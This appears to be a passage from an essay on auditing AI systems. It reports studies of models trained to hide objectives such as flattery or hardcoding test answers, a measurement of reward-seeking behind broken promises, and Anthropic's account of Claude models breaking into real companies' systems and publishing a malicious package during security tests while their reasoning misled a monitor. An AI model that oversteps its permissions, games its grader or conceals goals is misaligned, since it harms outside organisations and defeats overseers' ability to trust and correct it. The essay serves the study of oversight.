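Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box explanations often fail to identify causes. This is a fair criticism of tools such as LIME, but not of every test of inputs and outputs. For example, rerunning a loan application with only the postcode changed can show whether the postcode affected the decision, and it requires only black-box access. An auditor needs more access when the system has too many inputs to test, when she doesn't know which factor to suspect, or when she wants to know how the model came to use it.

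*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits and treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need. It points out that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, whatever is inside it. The results are also direct evidence of the system's behaviour, which documents only describe. That advantage is smaller for models that can recognise a test, but it is still a good reason to test behaviour even when auditors can study documents or internals.

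Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the models' parameters, or having them work at the developers' offices. Nuclear inspection already relies on site visits, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault that a model concealed. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 test, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

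Four teams are too few to compare auditing tools, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent running Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. It audited 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers had trained the models not to admit these behaviours. In each run, the agent could use ordinary chat and usually one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

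With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a black-box one, which raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that used the model's internals did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most robustly against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

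These results challenge the idea that auditors always do better with internal access, but they don't show that internal evidence is useless. The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. An internal tool revealed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed up on those features.

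The benchmark also tests only an auditor's first task, which is noticing the fault. An agent that correctly reports that a model flatters users doesn't have to explain why it does. Casper and colleagues could therefore be right about remedies even if black-box tools are the best way to detect faults.

### Identical behaviour with different causes

During training, an automatic grader scores a language model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

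Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what the model believes about its grader:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world where the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
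4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The measure is a simple difference:

gap = (broken promises if the grader wants the task finished) − (broken promises if the grader wants honesty)

A model that followed the wishes of OpenAI's leadership instead of the grader's would have a negative gap. The researchers tested an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time in one condition and 24% in the other, a gap of 16 percentage points. The later version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points.

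The documents had to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

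This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the later version did, because the two copies differed only in the documents they learned from. Højmark and colleagues concede that an unnoticed difference between the documents might have contributed. The finding applies to the tasks they tested and to versions of o3 without safety training, so it does not measure how the model the public used behaves.

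The cause of the lying matters when a developer tries to stop it. Suppose the developer starts rewarding honesty in the situations where it caught the model breaking promises. This might be enough if the model had never learned that promises matter. But if the model does whatever it expects the grader to reward, it may learn only that the grader now rewards honesty in those situations, and go back to breaking promises where it expects a different grader or none. More varied training might not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader gets the same reward as an honest one. Højmark and colleagues offer this mostly as an argument, with only preliminary experimental support, but it is a good reason to find the cause before retraining.

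### Why did Claude models attack real companies?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

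Anthropic first diagnosed the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think the real targets were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models kept writing this in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis, added a fourth incident, and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

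The best evidence for the new diagnosis comes from edited transcripts. Researchers returned to a chosen point in an incident, changed what the model had in front of it, and ran it again many times. This is an intervention much like editing a loan application, and it suggested different causes in different models:

| Model | What it did in the incident | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
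| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its practice target | A record showing that the company was real | It still accessed the company's site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As above | A notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Strong signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted about as often |
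| Claude Mythos 5 | As above | An unambiguous statement that the target was real | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
| An internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system after its own target shut down | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up within four steps every time |

A developer that knew only that all three models had attacked real systems might apply the same remedy to each. On this evidence, clearer rules about permission would have helped a lot with Opus 4.7, while proof that the company was real would not have helped at all. The research model mainly needed a way to give up. Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It stopped in 90% of runs when the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A rule at the start of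 a session lasting many hours would therefore probably not have been enough.

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it explained away. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so in about 1% of cases.

The experiments have weaknesses. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged it to continue, and other AI models classified most of the results. Methods for reading the model's internal state gave only weak support. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because its researchers have the most experience with them. This preference is strange, because relying on what the models wrote led to the mistake in July. However, Anthropic also trusts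 comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which favours the edited transcripts.

Written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors too. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions. Marusich and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who followed wrong predictions more often when a fluent explanation came with them.

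All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of the events, but they would need the same model to repeat the tests. Anthropic has also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, broad access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

The edited transcripts show what influenced the models at particular moments, but not how the models came to behave this way. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause, but it found a promising remedy by comparing results, without fully understanding the fault. While developing Mythos 5, it had left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. When it trained another version from the same midpoint with more tasks of this kind, the average score for biased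 reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

### Acting without knowing the cause

Supervisors can sometimes act without knowing how a product causes harm. Drug regulators restrict or withdraw a medicine when the evidence shows that it harms too many patients. Manufacturers withdrew thalidomide in the early 1960s after doctors linked it to birth defects, although researchers did not identify the protein it acts on until 2010.

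The same reasoning applies to AI when a simple restriction works whatever the cause of the fault. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. The software library removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, without its staff needing to know why a model had uploaded it. A financial supervisor could suspend the lender's model because of its approval rates and investigate afterwards. If a law let companies delay such measures until someone had explained the fault, the companies with the most opaque models could delay longest.

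A drug regulator has to know whether the drug or the illness is causing the harm, even if the mechanism stays unknown. Similarly, an AI supervisor needs to know whether the system caused a bad result, rather than the data a customer gave it or the staff who used it.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Unlike a drug, a model can change after approval or detect that it is being tested. Withdrawing a general-purpose model ends all its good uses along with the harmful one, so supervisors will often prefer to repair it.

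Withdrawing a model also doesn't ensure that its replacement fixes the problem. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. That is a large improvement, but a supervisor who had banned Mythos 5 and accepted either one would still have had much of the problem. These rates may overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the test tried to provoke harmful actions and the models correctly judged that it was a simulation.

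Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's defence of using AI for important decisions, also compares the problem with medicine. It argues that a doctor can diagnose and treat a viral illness even though nobody can trace every interaction between the virus and the patient's immune system. That is true, but the doctor needs the diagnosis to choose a treatment, because bacterial and viral infections can cause the same fever and antibiotics work only against bacteria.

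How much a supervisor needs to know therefore depends on what it plans to order. The results and a reasonable suspicion are enough for it to tell the lender to stop using its model. Before it tells the lender to remove postcodes and keep using the model, it should check that postcodes affect the decisions.
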